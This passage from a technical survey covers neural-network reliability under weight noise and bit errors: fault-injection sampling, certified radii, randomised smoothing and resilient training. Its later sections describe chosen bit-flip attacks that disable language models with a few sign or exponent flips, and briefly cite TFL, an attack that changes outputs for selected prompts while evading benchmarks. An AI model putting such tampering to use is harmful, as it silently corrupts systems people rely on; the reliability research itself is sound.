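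The runs must be independent draws of whatever varies in practice. Three million runs on one analog chip sample the read noise three million times but the programming errors only once. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of chips change a decision requires testing 3,000 chips, or programming one chip 3,000 times if chips differ only in their programming errors. The runs must also not have been used to design or tune the system, so *RACE-AIMC* uses held-out hardware runs for its statistical certificate.

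### How many faults to inject

Reliability engineers usually work from a list of possible faults, such as every bit of every weight stuck at 0 or at 1, and inject a random sample of them. Leveugle and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, showed how to choose the size of the sample for a required margin of error and confidence. The formula is

n = N / ( 1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)) ),

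where N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error and p the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The constant t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. The formula approximates the binomial distribution by a Gaussian and corrects for sampling from a finite list. Engineers who don't know p set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

Once the list of possible faults is long, its length hardly affects how many injections are needed. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, applied the formula to two image classifiers with a 1% margin of error and 99% confidence. ResNet-20 has 17 million possible stuck-bit faults and needs 16,625 injections, while MobileNetV2 has 141 million and needs 16,639. Injecting every fault took about 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 for MobileNetV2.

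The formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure. A fault drawn at random from the whole list meets this assumption because its probability of failure is the average over the list, even though a flip in the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight is far more dangerous than one in the last mantissa bit. The estimate for the whole network is therefore valid. The assumption fails when someone uses the same sample to compare layers or bits. Of the 16,625 faults sampled for ResNet-20, only 27 fall in the first layer, where the margin of error is about 25 percentage points instead of 1. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues report in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* that published studies have made this mistake.

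The remedy is to sample each group of faults separately. The table gives the number of injections for ResNet-20, again with a margin of 1% and 99% confidence.

| Sampling plan | Faults injected | The margin holds for |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 16,625 | The network's overall failure rate |
| One sample per layer | 307,650 | Each layer |
| One sample per bit position in each layer, p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | Each bit position in each layer |
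| The same, with p predicted from the weights | 207,837 | Each bit position in each layer, if the predictions are right |
| Every fault | 17,174,144 | No sampling error |

The fourth plan predicts p from how far a flip in that bit position moves a weight on average, scaled to lie between 0 and 0.5. The prediction is a heuristic, so the margin is no longer guaranteed. If applied literally, it gives p = 0 to the bit position with the smallest effect, and the formula then requires no injections for that position.

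A fixed margin also works poorly for rare failures. The paper on iterative sampling gives the example of an estimate of 0.16% with a margin of 5%, which only shows that the true rate is between 0 and 5.16%. A margin of 0.1% would require 48,542 injections from a list of just 50,000 faults, mostly because p is set to 0.5. If 27 of 16,625 faults cause a failure (0.16%), the 95% binomial interval runs from about 0.11% to 0.24%, much narrower than the planned margin of 1%. The iterative method therefore injects faults in batches and recalculates the margin from the observed failure rate. For a margin of 0.01%, it needed about 66% fewer injections than the one-step formula on ResNet-20 and 90% fewer on MobileNetV2.

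Iterative methods can stop too early. If no failure has occurred in the first few batches, the Gaussian formula gives a margin of zero, so a campaign that relied on it alone would stop at once. The binomial limit of 3/n avoids this. Checking repeatedly and stopping at a convenient moment also lowers the true confidence unless the calculation accounts for the repeated checks.

As in the earlier 4-bit example, a random sample can miss every dangerous fault. If 100 of ResNet-20's 17 million faults change a decision, a sample of 16,625 faults will miss all of them 91% of the time, although its estimate of the failure rate will still be accurate.

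### Random images on random chips

A manufacturer may care more about the average error rate over future images and future chips than about one decision. This average has two sources of sampling error, because both the test images and the bit-error patterns are samples. Stutz and colleagues prove a bound that covers both. If they test n images with l random patterns, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate exceeds the measured one by less than

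√( ln((n + 1)/δ) / n ) · ( 1 + √(n/l) ).

With 10,000 images, a million patterns and 99% confidence, this slack is 4.1 percentage points. With 100,000 images it falls to 1.7. (The paper prints δ = 0.99, but its figures match δ = 0.01.) More patterns would barely help, because with 10,000 images the slack can't fall below 3.7 points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 21 million labelled images, even with unlimited patterns. The paper's main experiments use 50 simulated chips, for which the formula gives a useless slack of 56 points.

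The bound requires the sampled error patterns to be independent of each other, but the bits within a pattern may be correlated. It therefore also covers chips whose errors line up along memory columns, provided the sampled patterns come from such chips.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its mean. The result is looser than necessary because the proof omits a factor of 2 in the exponent and bounds the failure rate of each test image separately, which introduces the n + 1. The separate bounds do show that each image's measured failure rate is close to its true one. For the overall average alone, one can apply the inequality to each pattern's average error over all the images, and the slack in the first case drops from 4.1 points to 1.8.

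Giving each of the 10,000 images its own fresh error pattern works better still, because the results are then 10,000 independent trials and the binomial interval applies directly. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, the 99% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 5.5%, a slack of half a percentage point. This takes 10,000 runs, whereas testing every image with each of a million patterns takes ten billion.

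All these figures are averages over chips. Bounding the share of chips that fall below a required accuracy on the test set requires counting how many simulated chips do. If none of 50 simulated chips falls below it, then with 95% confidence at most 5.8% of all chips do.

### Voting over noisy weights

Counting failures doesn't show how the network behaves under perturbations that the noise rarely produces, including those an attacker would choose. Randomised smoothing can cover these perturbations by replacing the network with a smoothed classifier. This classifier runs the network many times, adding fresh independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight each time, and returns the most frequent class.

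Cohen and colleagues proved the key theorem in 2019 for noise added to the input, but it applies to any vector, including the weights. In the form that Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give, the winning class stays the same for every change δ with

‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the probability that a noisy copy chooses the winning class, or a lower bound on it above one half. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

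Adding δ shifts the centre of the Gaussian cloud of noisy weights. The clouds before and after the shift overlap, so p cannot fall abruptly. It falls fastest when a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the weights that produce the winning class from those that don't. Then p drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which equals one half exactly at the certified radius. The argument assumes nothing about the network's structure, so depth, ReLUs and products of weights don't loosen the bound.

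In practice, p has to be estimated. If 100,000 noisy copies all agree, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 3.81σ. There is a 0.1% chance that the sampling was misleading, but otherwise the certificate covers every change within the radius, including the most damaging one.

### How far the radius reaches

With σ = 0.01, the radius is 0.038. The table compares this radius with the typical size of several perturbations in a network with a million 8-bit weights and a weight range of 1.

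| Perturbation | 2-norm | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Flip of the fourth-lowest bit of one weight | 0.031 | 0.8 |
| Flip of the sign bit of one weight | 0.50 | 13 |
| Rounding all weights to 13 bits | 0.035 | 0.9 |
| Rounding all weights to 8 bits | 1.1 | 30 |
| The Gaussian noise used for the vote | 10 | 260 |
| Random bit errors at a rate of 1% | 58 | 1,500 |

The certificate covers a flip in any one of the lowest four bits of any single weight, but not a sign flip or ordinary 8-bit rounding. More samples would hardly help, since ten million unanimous copies would raise the radius only to 0.048. The radius grows in proportion to σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, but σ would have to be 0.13 to cover a sign flip and 0.3 to cover 8-bit rounding. For few networks would the noisy copies still agree nearly unanimously with noise that large relative to the weights.

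Measurements on a trained network show the same difference in scale. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) reports signal-to-noise ratios of 33.6 decibels for 8-bit rounding and −0.65 decibels for bit errors at a rate of 1%. The rounding error vector is therefore about 2% as long as the weight vector, while the bit error vector is slightly longer than the weight vector.

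The fifth row of the table shows why the radius is so small. The noisy copies keep the decision after random changes of length 10, yet the certificate covers only changes up to length 0.038. In a million dimensions, a random change typically moves only about σ in any particular direction, so the samples carry little information about a longer step in the worst direction. Rounding errors usually behave more like random noise than like an attack, and samples with nine times as much noise per weight as 8-bit rounding suggest that such rounding is harmless. The theorem cannot use this evidence because it must allow for the worst change of the same length.

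Smoothing also compares poorly with ModelStar, which certified most test images when each of the 802,816 weights in the first layer moved by up to 0.03% of the range. Together, such changes can have a Euclidean length of 0.27, so smoothing would need σ = 0.07 and nearly unanimous votes to cover them. But smoothing handles noise in all layers at once and needs no access to the network's structure.

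Floating-point rounding can break this certificate too. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that subtracts a number a from its input x, adds it back and checks whether the result is exactly x. Because of rounding, the outcome depends on where x came from. The usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around one point, although the smoothed classifier's decision changed at a distance of about 0.8. Voráček and Hein also give a sound procedure that takes almost no extra time for quantised inputs such as images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the usual procedure.

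### The network behind the vote

The certificate applies to the majority vote of the noisy copies, but most devices run the network only once, with the weights they have, and that single answer can differ from the majority's. To use the guarantee, a device must add fresh noise to its possibly corrupted weights and run the network many times for each decision. Near the edge of the certified radius, the winning class may have barely more than half the votes, so even a large sample can pick the wrong class. At half the radius in the example above, each noisy copy still chooses the certified class with a probability of at least 97%.

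Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) applied smoothing to the weights of ResNet-18 in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*. A watermark is a set of trigger images with unusual labels that the owner teaches the network. If a suspect network gives the same labels, it is probably a copy. They certified the median accuracy of noisy copies of the network on the trigger images. After any weight change of length less than ε, this median is at least the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile of the noisy copies' accuracies before the change, which is the 16th percentile for ε = σ.

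The experiments used σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and trigger images with overlaid text, the certified accuracy was 100% for weight changes of length up to 0.6, 93% at 0.8, 51% at 1.0 and 5% at 1.2. The most damaging weight changes found by a search reduced the network's ordinary accuracy to 67% at length 1.0 and 8% at 1.8. The certified radius is thus of the same order as the length of a change that destroys most of the network's accuracy, though the certificate covers only the trigger images. One pass of fine-tuning at a low learning rate moved the weights by 2 to 3, so a thief who fine-tuned the network would move its weights outside the certified region well before the pass ended.

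Their removal attacks also show that a robust vote over noisy copies is poor evidence of how the network behaves without noise. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the median accuracy of the noisy copies on the trigger images was still 100%, while the network without noise had 9%, about chance level. In another attack, the median fell to 0% while the network without noise kept 27%. Both attacks changed the weights by more than the certified radius, so these results don't contradict the theorem.

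### Language models

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theorem to the question of how much fine-tuning can damage a language model. They found that random noise leaves benchmark scores almost unchanged up to a certain size, beyond which the scores collapse. They call the stable region a basin. Along the worst direction they could find, the scores collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

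Their theorem applies to any score between 0 and 1. Let s be the model's average score over Gaussian noise in the weights. After any weight change Δ, the new average over the same noise is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) − ‖Δ‖₂/σ ).

This certifies the average benchmark score of a model with noisy weights. It does not certify the model without noise or the answer to any particular prompt. They suggest using one randomly drawn noisy copy, and give a second theorem to bound how far its score can fall below the average. That theorem needs a Lipschitz constant for the score, but a score that counts right and wrong answers jumps whenever an answer changes, so no finite constant exists. A simpler argument still shows that if the average is at least 0.9, at most a fifth of noisy copies can score below 0.5.

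Their example tests whether Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, responds safely to a set of harmful requests called AdvBench. They estimate the average score from 100,000 samples, using the binomial interval at 99% confidence. With σ = 0.003, they report an average of at least 0.9. The theorem then guarantees an average of at least 0.61 after a weight change of length 0.003, and at least 0.50 after one of length 0.0038.

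The paper gives the guaranteed region as about 0.01, but at that distance the figures above guarantee an average of only 2%. A σ of 0.01 or a nearly perfect noisy score would fit that region better. The paper gives σ as 0.003 in the main text but 0.03 in the appendix, for what appears to be the same experiment.

Even the larger radius is far smaller than real weight changes. The mildest fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues measured, on AdvBench at a very low learning rate, moved the weights by 0.071, and ordinary fine-tuning on a set of instructions moved them by 0.25 to 3.1. The distance to a separately trained mathematics model was 1,821. They acknowledge that none of these changes lies in the guaranteed region, although most are shorter than the random noise the model tolerates, which has a length of about 251.

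The guaranteed radius would also be too small to cover hardware noise such as rounding. Rounding seven billion weights to 8 bits moves the weight vector a Euclidean distance of about 95 if the weights span a range of 1, and about 9.5 if they span 0.1. Even the smaller distance is almost a thousand times the guaranteed radius.

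## How do the guarantees compare with fault-injection results?

Certified radii are usually far smaller than the weight changes that visibly harm a network in experiments. Three things can contribute to this difference. The certificate may be loose, with a radius smaller than the network's true worst-case tolerance. An attack used in the experiments may be weak and change the weights more than necessary. Random faults rarely resemble the worst case, so a network often keeps its decision under random noise well above that tolerance.

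All three gaps appear in the two-weight network from the first section. The attack's perturbation there is twice the certified radius. The loose certificate contributes a factor of 1.33 and the weak attack a factor of 1.5. Random noise 20% above the true tolerance leaves the decision unchanged 98.5% of the time. In a real network the true tolerance is usually unknown, which makes the gaps harder to separate.

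### Certified radius and attack size

Weng and colleagues compared their certified radii with an attack on ten-layer networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, clothing images (MNIST-Fashion) and house numbers (SVHN). The attack changed the weights of one layer at a time. For each layer, the table gives the attack's largest weight change divided by the certified radius.

| Dataset | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 (last) |
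|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21,000 | 1,800 | 170 | 9 |
| MNIST-Fashion | 12,500 | 1,300 | 110 | 9 |
| SVHN | 5,800 | 480 | 45 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 800 | 80 | 6 |

These ratios overstate how loose the certificate is, because the attack had the harder task of changing chosen labels without disturbing the rest. It largely succeeded, with accuracy falling only from 97.8% to about 94% on MNIST and from 56.7% to about 51% on CIFAR-10.

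In the last layer, the certificate is exact for any given image, so the remaining factor of 3 to 9 must come from the attack's extra requirements and from differences between the images involved. If the same factor applied in layer 7, the certificate there would be loose by a factor of about 1,300 to 2,400, depending on the dataset. In layer 9, which has a single ReLU layer between the noise and the output, the same estimate gives 11 to 20. These figures are rough. A hidden layer usually gives the attacker more weights to change, so the extra requirements may hinder the attack less there, in which case the certificate would be even looser.

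A better test would search for the smallest weight change that flips the decision the certificate covers. Any such flip would put an upper limit on how loose the certificate is for that image.

### What the radii mean in bits

Zubair and colleagues give ModelStar's radii as percentages of the range of the weights, which convert directly to bits of precision. The table's last column gives the lowest precision at which half a quantisation step is still within the certified noise.

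| Network for MNIST or photographs | Noisy layer | Certified noise | Images certified | Rounding covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1st | 0.03% | 189 of 200 | 11 bits |
| VGG19, photographs | 1st fully connected | 0.01% | 15 of 20 | 13 bits |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1st convolutional | 0.5% | 20 of 20 | 7 bits |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2nd convolutional | 0.2% | 20 of 20 | 8 bits |
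| MNIST, convolutional | 3rd convolutional | 0.05% | 20 of 20 | 10 bits |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4th convolutional | 0.04% | 20 of 20 | 11 bits |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5th convolutional | 0.03% | 20 of 20 | 11 bits |

Rounding to 8 bits requires a certified radius of at least 0.196% of the weight range. Only the first two of the five convolutional layers have a radius that large, and the fifth layer's is 6.5 times too small. The last two of the network's three fully connected layers probably tolerate much more noise. Zubair and colleagues started their tests of those two layers at 2% and 15% of the range, respectively. If all 20 images passed at those levels, as they did at the starting levels for the convolutional layers, the certificates would cover rounding to 5 and 3 bits, respectively.

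Every row assumes that the other layers are exact, but an 8-bit network has rounding errors in all of them. Separate certificates for each layer do not combine into one for the whole network, because errors that are harmless alone can add up. Zubair and colleagues certified some images with two noisy layers. For one image of a zero, the weights in the third and fourth layers could both move by 0.01% of the third layer's range, which corresponds to 13 bits in the third layer.

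Rounding to 8 bits usually does little harm in practice. In the tests by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 8-bit MNIST networks agreed with the originals on about 99% of test images. The certificates for the later convolutional layers therefore require two or three more bits than whole networks for the same task normally need. Rounding produces only one set of errors, and a certificate must cover the most damaging set of the same size, so this gap doesn't prove that the certificates are loose.

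Zubair and colleagues acknowledge there may be a noticeable gap between ModelStar's bounds and the behaviour of randomly perturbed networks. They expect a smaller gap between the bounds and the true worst case. They have not measured either gap and say that doing so needs further research.

### Random and searched noise within the same limits

Sampling and searching within the same perturbation set can show how far random noise falls short of the worst case. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, did this in simulations of analog chips, assuming that write-verify keeps every weight within 0.03 of its intended value. They compared the worst of 100,000 random sets of errors with the worst set found by an optimisation algorithm. They also ran a slightly modified version of an earlier search method by other researchers. The table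 gives the accuracy in each case.

| Network and dataset | No noise | Worst of 100,000 random draws | Earlier search | Yan and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 13.44% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 10.00% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 10.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.50% | 0.00% |
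| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Random sampling missed the worst case by a wide margin and took 900 minutes for LeNet, compared with 5.5 for the new search. The earlier search mostly stopped at the accuracy of guessing, which is what a network gets if it gives every image the same label. The new search found the true worst case for ResNet-18, an accuracy of zero. It lowered LeNet's accuracy to 7.35%, and a better search might lower it further.

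The last-layer example with 512 features, all equal to 1, helps explain why sampling misses such cases. If each of the 1,024 weights of two competing classes can move by up to ε, the worst case narrows the gap between their logits by 1,024ε. Uniform random errors typically change the gap by about 18ε, and the worst of 100,000 draws changes it by about 80ε. Ten times as many draws would raise this to only about 90ε. In the worst case that Yan and colleagues found for LeNet, most weights had either not moved or moved by the full 0.03, a pattern that independent random errors almost never produce.

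If the noise model is right, the random draws show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 chips in 100,000 would have a LeNet accuracy below 97.34%. That could satisfy a manufacturer concerned only with random variation. But the search shows that no certificate can cover all the errors that write-verify permits, because some of them ruin the network. Yan and colleagues conclude that safety-critical users may need to test every programmed chip instead of a random sample. The network's confidence scores would be a poor substitute for such tests, because the worst-case LeNet had an average confidence of 0.90 in its wrong answers and 0.47 in its correct ones.

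The same research group has since put more weight on how rare the worst case is. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026), Qin, Zheng and colleagues repeat the warning that 100,000 random runs can seem to have converged and still miss failures with close to 100% error. But they say such failures may be too rare to serve as a practical design target. They prefer a percentile, such as the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips reach. This percentile is easy to bound by sampling. With 95% confidence, it is at least as high as the lowest accuracy among 299 random chips.

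Yan and colleagues also looked for a noise level low enough that the worst case their search found lowered accuracy by no more than five percentage points. This level was 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, worst-case accuracy was below 20% even at 0.001. These levels are not guarantees, because a better search could find noise of the same size that lowers accuracy further.

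A rough comparison with ModelStar is possible for MNIST. Judging by the formula that Yan and colleagues use to combine several memory cells into one weight, LeNet's limit of 0.009 seems to mean about 0.9% of the largest weight. That is about 0.45% of the weights' range if they spread equally far either side of zero. ModelStar's radii for the convolutional layers run from 0.03% to 0.5% of the range, so on this reading they are at most about 15 times smaller than the noise that LeNet seems to withstand. The gaps in Weng and colleagues' table are much larger, with factors in the thousands. But the networks and tests differ. ModelStar certifies one image at a time with one noisy layer, while Yan and colleagues search for the single set of errors across all layers that does the most damage over the whole test set.

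### Random and chosen bit errors

For bit errors, the gap between random and chosen faults is even wider. Stutz and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 5.5 million weights, stored at 8 bits each, or 44 million bits in total. For random faults, the table gives the network's average test error over 50 fault patterns. For chosen faults, it gives the highest test error from 80 attack runs on a network of the same type, which had an error of 4.89% without faults.

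| Faults | Approximate number of flipped bits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.32% |
| Random, rate 0.05% | 22,000 | 5.10% |
| Random, rate 0.1% | 44,000 | 5.54% |
| Random, rate 0.5% | 220,000 | 11.28% |
| Random, rate 1% | 440,000 | 32.05% |
| Random, rate 1.5% | 660,000 | 68.65% |
| Chosen | 160 | 91.18% |

Guessing gives an error of 90%, so 160 chosen flips make the classifier about as inaccurate as guessing, while 660,000 random flips leave it better than guessing. Results vary considerably around the averages from chip to chip. The standard deviation across error patterns was 6 percentage points at a rate of 1%, and 9 at 1.5%.

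Robustness to random bit errors also depends heavily on how the bits encode the weights. A network with a single symmetric grid for all its weights and a version with a separate grid for each layer had almost the same classification error without faults. At a bit error rate of 0.05%, the error was 86% with the single grid and 5.5% with separate grids. Robustness depends on the task as well. On Tiny ImageNet, a bit error rate of 0.001% raised the classification error of a network with ordinary quantisation by more than seven percentage points.

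The strength of the attack matters as much as whether the faults are random or chosen. With 160 flips, an older attack raised the error to only 34%. One version of Stutz and colleagues' own attack reached only 8.5% with 320 flips, which on its own would have suggested that the network was almost immune, but another version reached 91% with the same number of flips on the same network.

None of the certificates in the earlier sections comes close to covering 160 simultaneous flips. But for single flips in the six small MNIST networks, BFAVerifier settled every task with fixed inputs, so there is no gap between certificate and attack in those tasks.

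### A few sign flips in large networks

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested sign-bit flips on 48 much larger networks, all image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently reduce accuracy, but 43 of the 48 networks lost more than 60% of their original accuracy after ten chosen flips. Network size had no clear effect on vulnerability.

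Their results also show how quickly the best known attack can change. On an 8-bit version of ResNet-50, an earlier attack needed five flips to remove 99.7% of the accuracy, and a single flip removed only 5.5%. Galil and colleagues found a single flip that removes 99.4%. The earlier result was evidence only that nobody had yet found such a flip, not that ResNet-50 tolerates any single flip.

They also tested three language models on 50 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of problems solved.

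| Model | No faults | Random sign flips | Chosen sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 70% after 27 flips | 0% after 2 flips |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% after 100 flips | 4% after 4 flips |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 94% | 92% after 100 flips | 0% after 17 flips |

Random flips led to four, three and one fewer correct answers out of 50, which could partly be chance. The losses from chosen flips are clear: after two flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped attempting the problems and repeated the same sentence over and over. This model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each word or word fragment. The two flips were in different subnetworks, yet they disrupted whole answers. Galil and colleagues suggest that the damaged subnetworks corrupt the model's internal representation of the text, and that later steps carry the error forward.

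For exponent bits, by contrast, one chosen flip of the top bit reduced all three models to 0% accuracy. A random flip of this kind can be nearly as bad, and in one test it cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78% to 6%. The worst case is therefore not rare for these bits, and random fault injection finds it quickly, which fits the earlier analysis of floating-point weights.

For smaller language models that classify text, Galil and colleagues report that chosen sign flips removed 70% to 83% of the accuracy, averaged over attacks of 10 to 100 flips. Taken literally, these figures imply accuracies of 15% to 27%. The tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing should be right about half the time. Either the flips often reversed the answers, or the reported reduction does not follow the paper's definition.

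Average accuracy is not always a good measure of the damage. Galil and colleagues cite TFL, a 2026 attack that changes a language model's output for selected prompts while largely preserving its performance on others. A benchmark could easily miss such a change.

The certificates for language models do not cover most of these faults. The smoothing certificate for Qwen2.5-7B guarantees that the average score of noisy copies stays at 0.50 or more only for weight changes of length up to 0.0038. A sign flip changes a weight by twice its magnitude, so the certificate covers a single sign flip only in a weight of magnitude below 0.0019.

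### Are earlier layers more vulnerable?

Weng and colleagues observed that both the certified radius and the attack size shrink towards the input, and concluded that shallower layers are more vulnerable. The certified radius cannot support this conclusion, because the certificate loosens with each layer it passes through, so the radius would shrink even if all layers were equally robust.

The attack sizes are better evidence, but they show a much weaker trend. From layer 10 to layer 7, the certified radius falls by a factor of 4,000 to 9,000, while the attack's largest weight change falls by a factor of 1.7 on MNIST and a little over 4 on the other datasets. Much of the fall in weight change occurs between layers 10 and 9. From layer 9 to layer 7, it falls by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6. The last layer also has just ten neurons. If the hidden layers are wider, an attack on them can spread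 the change over more weights and move each one less, whatever their depth. Weng and colleagues attacked only the last four layers, so their results don't extend to the first six.

Other experiments give some support to the idea that early layers are more sensitive. In 2017, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman added Gaussian noise to one layer of a convolutional network at a time and, according to Zubair and colleagues, found that noise in the lower layers did more harm. For analog chips, *CorrectNet* (2022) suggests this is because later layers can amplify errors from earlier ones, in addition to the errors each layer adds. Galil and colleagues found that one chosen sign flip in the first ten layers of ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier, removed 93.9% of the accuracy, compared with 0.01% for one in the last ten.

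But the pattern is not universal. When Stutz and colleagues restricted 320 chosen flips to a single layer, the error rose to 89% for the first convolutional layer and 91% for the last. Which layer was more vulnerable depended on the training. In a network trained with a limit on the size of its weights, the error was 61% for the first layer and 36% for the last, but after training on chosen bit errors it was 12% for the first and 26% for the last. Yan and colleagues' worst-case search on LeNet changed a larger share of the weights in the convolutional layers and the last layer than in the layers between. Language models vary as well. For Qwen3-4B, four chosen flips were enough when they could be anywhere in the network, but Galil and colleagues needed 28 to do the same damage using only the first five blocks of layers.

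Engineers deciding which layers to protect should rely on fault injection in their own network rather than on how the certified radius varies with depth, because in Weng and colleagues' tests that variation mostly reflected the certificate's loss of precision.

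## Can training or architecture make the guarantees stronger?

The bounds so far apply to networks that are already trained. Engineers can also train or design a network to withstand weight noise, which may raise its certified radius, its resilience in experiments, or both. But a larger radius is not always an improvement. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight doubles the radius without changing any decision, and the network tolerates no more noise relative to its weights. A fair comparison therefore gives the radius as a fraction of the weights' range.

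### Rounding within a certified radius

Weng and colleagues use certified radii to guide rounding. Their quantiser looks for rounded weights that minimise the training loss while keeping each weight within a set distance of its trained value. They set this limit separately for each layer by calculating the layer's certified radius for 100 training images and taking a percentile, usually the median. The algorithm keeps two copies of the weights, one on the quantisation grid and one within the limits, and gradually reduces the difference between them.

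On an eight-layer network for SVHN, the limits raised test accuracy after rounding by about ten percentage points, almost matching the unrounded network. But they don't certify the decision on each input. If the limit is the median, half of the 100 images have a radius no larger than the limit, and a new image may have an even smaller one. Each radius also assumes that only one layer is noisy, but rounding changes every layer.

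In the early layers of a deep network, the limits are probably impossible to meet. The certified radius for layer 7 of the ten-layer SVHN network was 0.000004. An 8-bit grid in this scheme has 129 values, and intervals extending 0.000004 either side of each value cover only about 0.001 in total. Trained weights usually spread much more widely, so the original and rounded weights cannot all match to within the limits. The limits then only pull the rounded weights towards the original ones.

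The exact size of the limit also has little effect on accuracy. In a six-layer network at 6 bits, accuracy was 83.4% when the limit was the smallest of the 100 radii, 83% when it was the largest, and 82.7% when it was twice the largest. At ten times the largest, accuracy fell to 76.1%. A small limit chosen without any certificate might work just as well.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Tsai and colleagues train with a loss that includes their own margin bound:

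classification loss + λ · (largest loss of margin that the bound allows) + μ · (sum of the layers' largest row sums and column sums).

The second term favours networks whose margins the bound protects better. The third term is meant to improve performance on new data, and it also limits the norms that are multiplied together in the bound.

With λ = 1, the sum of the first two terms would be an upper bound on the worst-case loss if the faults in the formula were corrected. The experiments use a λ of around 0.01 for MNIST and 0.0005 for CIFAR-10, so the training loss is no longer an upper bound. Such small values suggest that the bound is too large to minimise with λ = 1.

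Tsai and colleagues measure resilience by searching for damaging weight changes with 200 gradient steps. The table gives the accuracy of a four-layer MNIST network under this attack. The last column is for a network trained directly on weights that the attack had altered.

| Largest change per weight | Standard training | Loss with margin bound | Training on attacked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.32% | 80.3% | 10% |
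| 0.005 | 19.01% | 50.2% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 9.74% | 39.83% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 8.92% | 39.57% | 12% |

The new loss clearly helps, but the true worst case is probably lower than these figures. Doubling the permitted change from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the result by only 0.26 points, which suggests that the attack had stopped finding more damaging perturbations.

Training for resilience also lowered accuracy when there was no noise. With standard training, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 58.7% without noise and 13.1% under changes of up to 0.001. The new loss gave 51.1% and 33.9%, and a larger λ gave 42.7% and 38.7%. Rounding to 2 bits lowered accuracy by 28.7 points for a network trained with the new loss and by 85.1 points for a standard one. Each pass through the training data took about 30% longer with the new loss.

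The norm penalty may not be essential. In a test with 1,000 training images, accuracy under changes of up to 0.001 was 75.1% with the norm penalty and 74.7% with ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. All these experiments measure accuracy under attack, so they do not show whether the certified radius grew relative to the range of the weights.

### Training a whole box of weights

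Training can produce a certificate directly if it minimises a worst-case bound in full. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues (2022) replace each weight with an interval. These intervals define a box of possible networks. Interval arithmetic gives the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest for every other class. The loss calculated from these logits is at least as large as the loss of any network in the box, so if it is below 0.69 for an example, every network in the box classifies that example correctly.

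The method is meant for continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn. Keeping the weights for each new task inside the box for the earlier ones limits how much the network can forget. *HINT* (2024) adds a second network that generates the intervals, whose midpoints can serve as the weights of an ordinary network. A chip designer could deploy these midpoint weights and treat the box as the tolerance for errors in rounding them or programming them into the chip. The box would probably have to be narrow in a deep network, because interval bounds widen quickly with depth.

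Xu and colleagues' small MNIST experiment is closer to the weight noise problem, but its certified losses were too large to guarantee a typical decision.

More recent certified training mostly concerns changes to the input. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes SABR, which improves both ordinary and certified accuracy by passing smaller boxes of inputs through the network. The same idea might work for boxes of weights. The paper also describes adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network against the worst weight change that a search can find. The search can miss worse changes, so this method can improve measured resilience but does not provide a certificate.

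### Why clipping the weights helps

How bits encode the weights by itself greatly affects a network's robustness to bit errors. Stutz and colleagues changed the encoding of a CIFAR-10 network, and each row below adds one change to the row before.

| 8-bit encoding | Test error without faults | Test error at a bit error rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One symmetric grid for the network | 4.63% | 90.71% |
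| Separate grid for each layer | 4.36% | 24.76% |
| Grid fitted to the smallest and largest weight | 4.36% | 40.78% |
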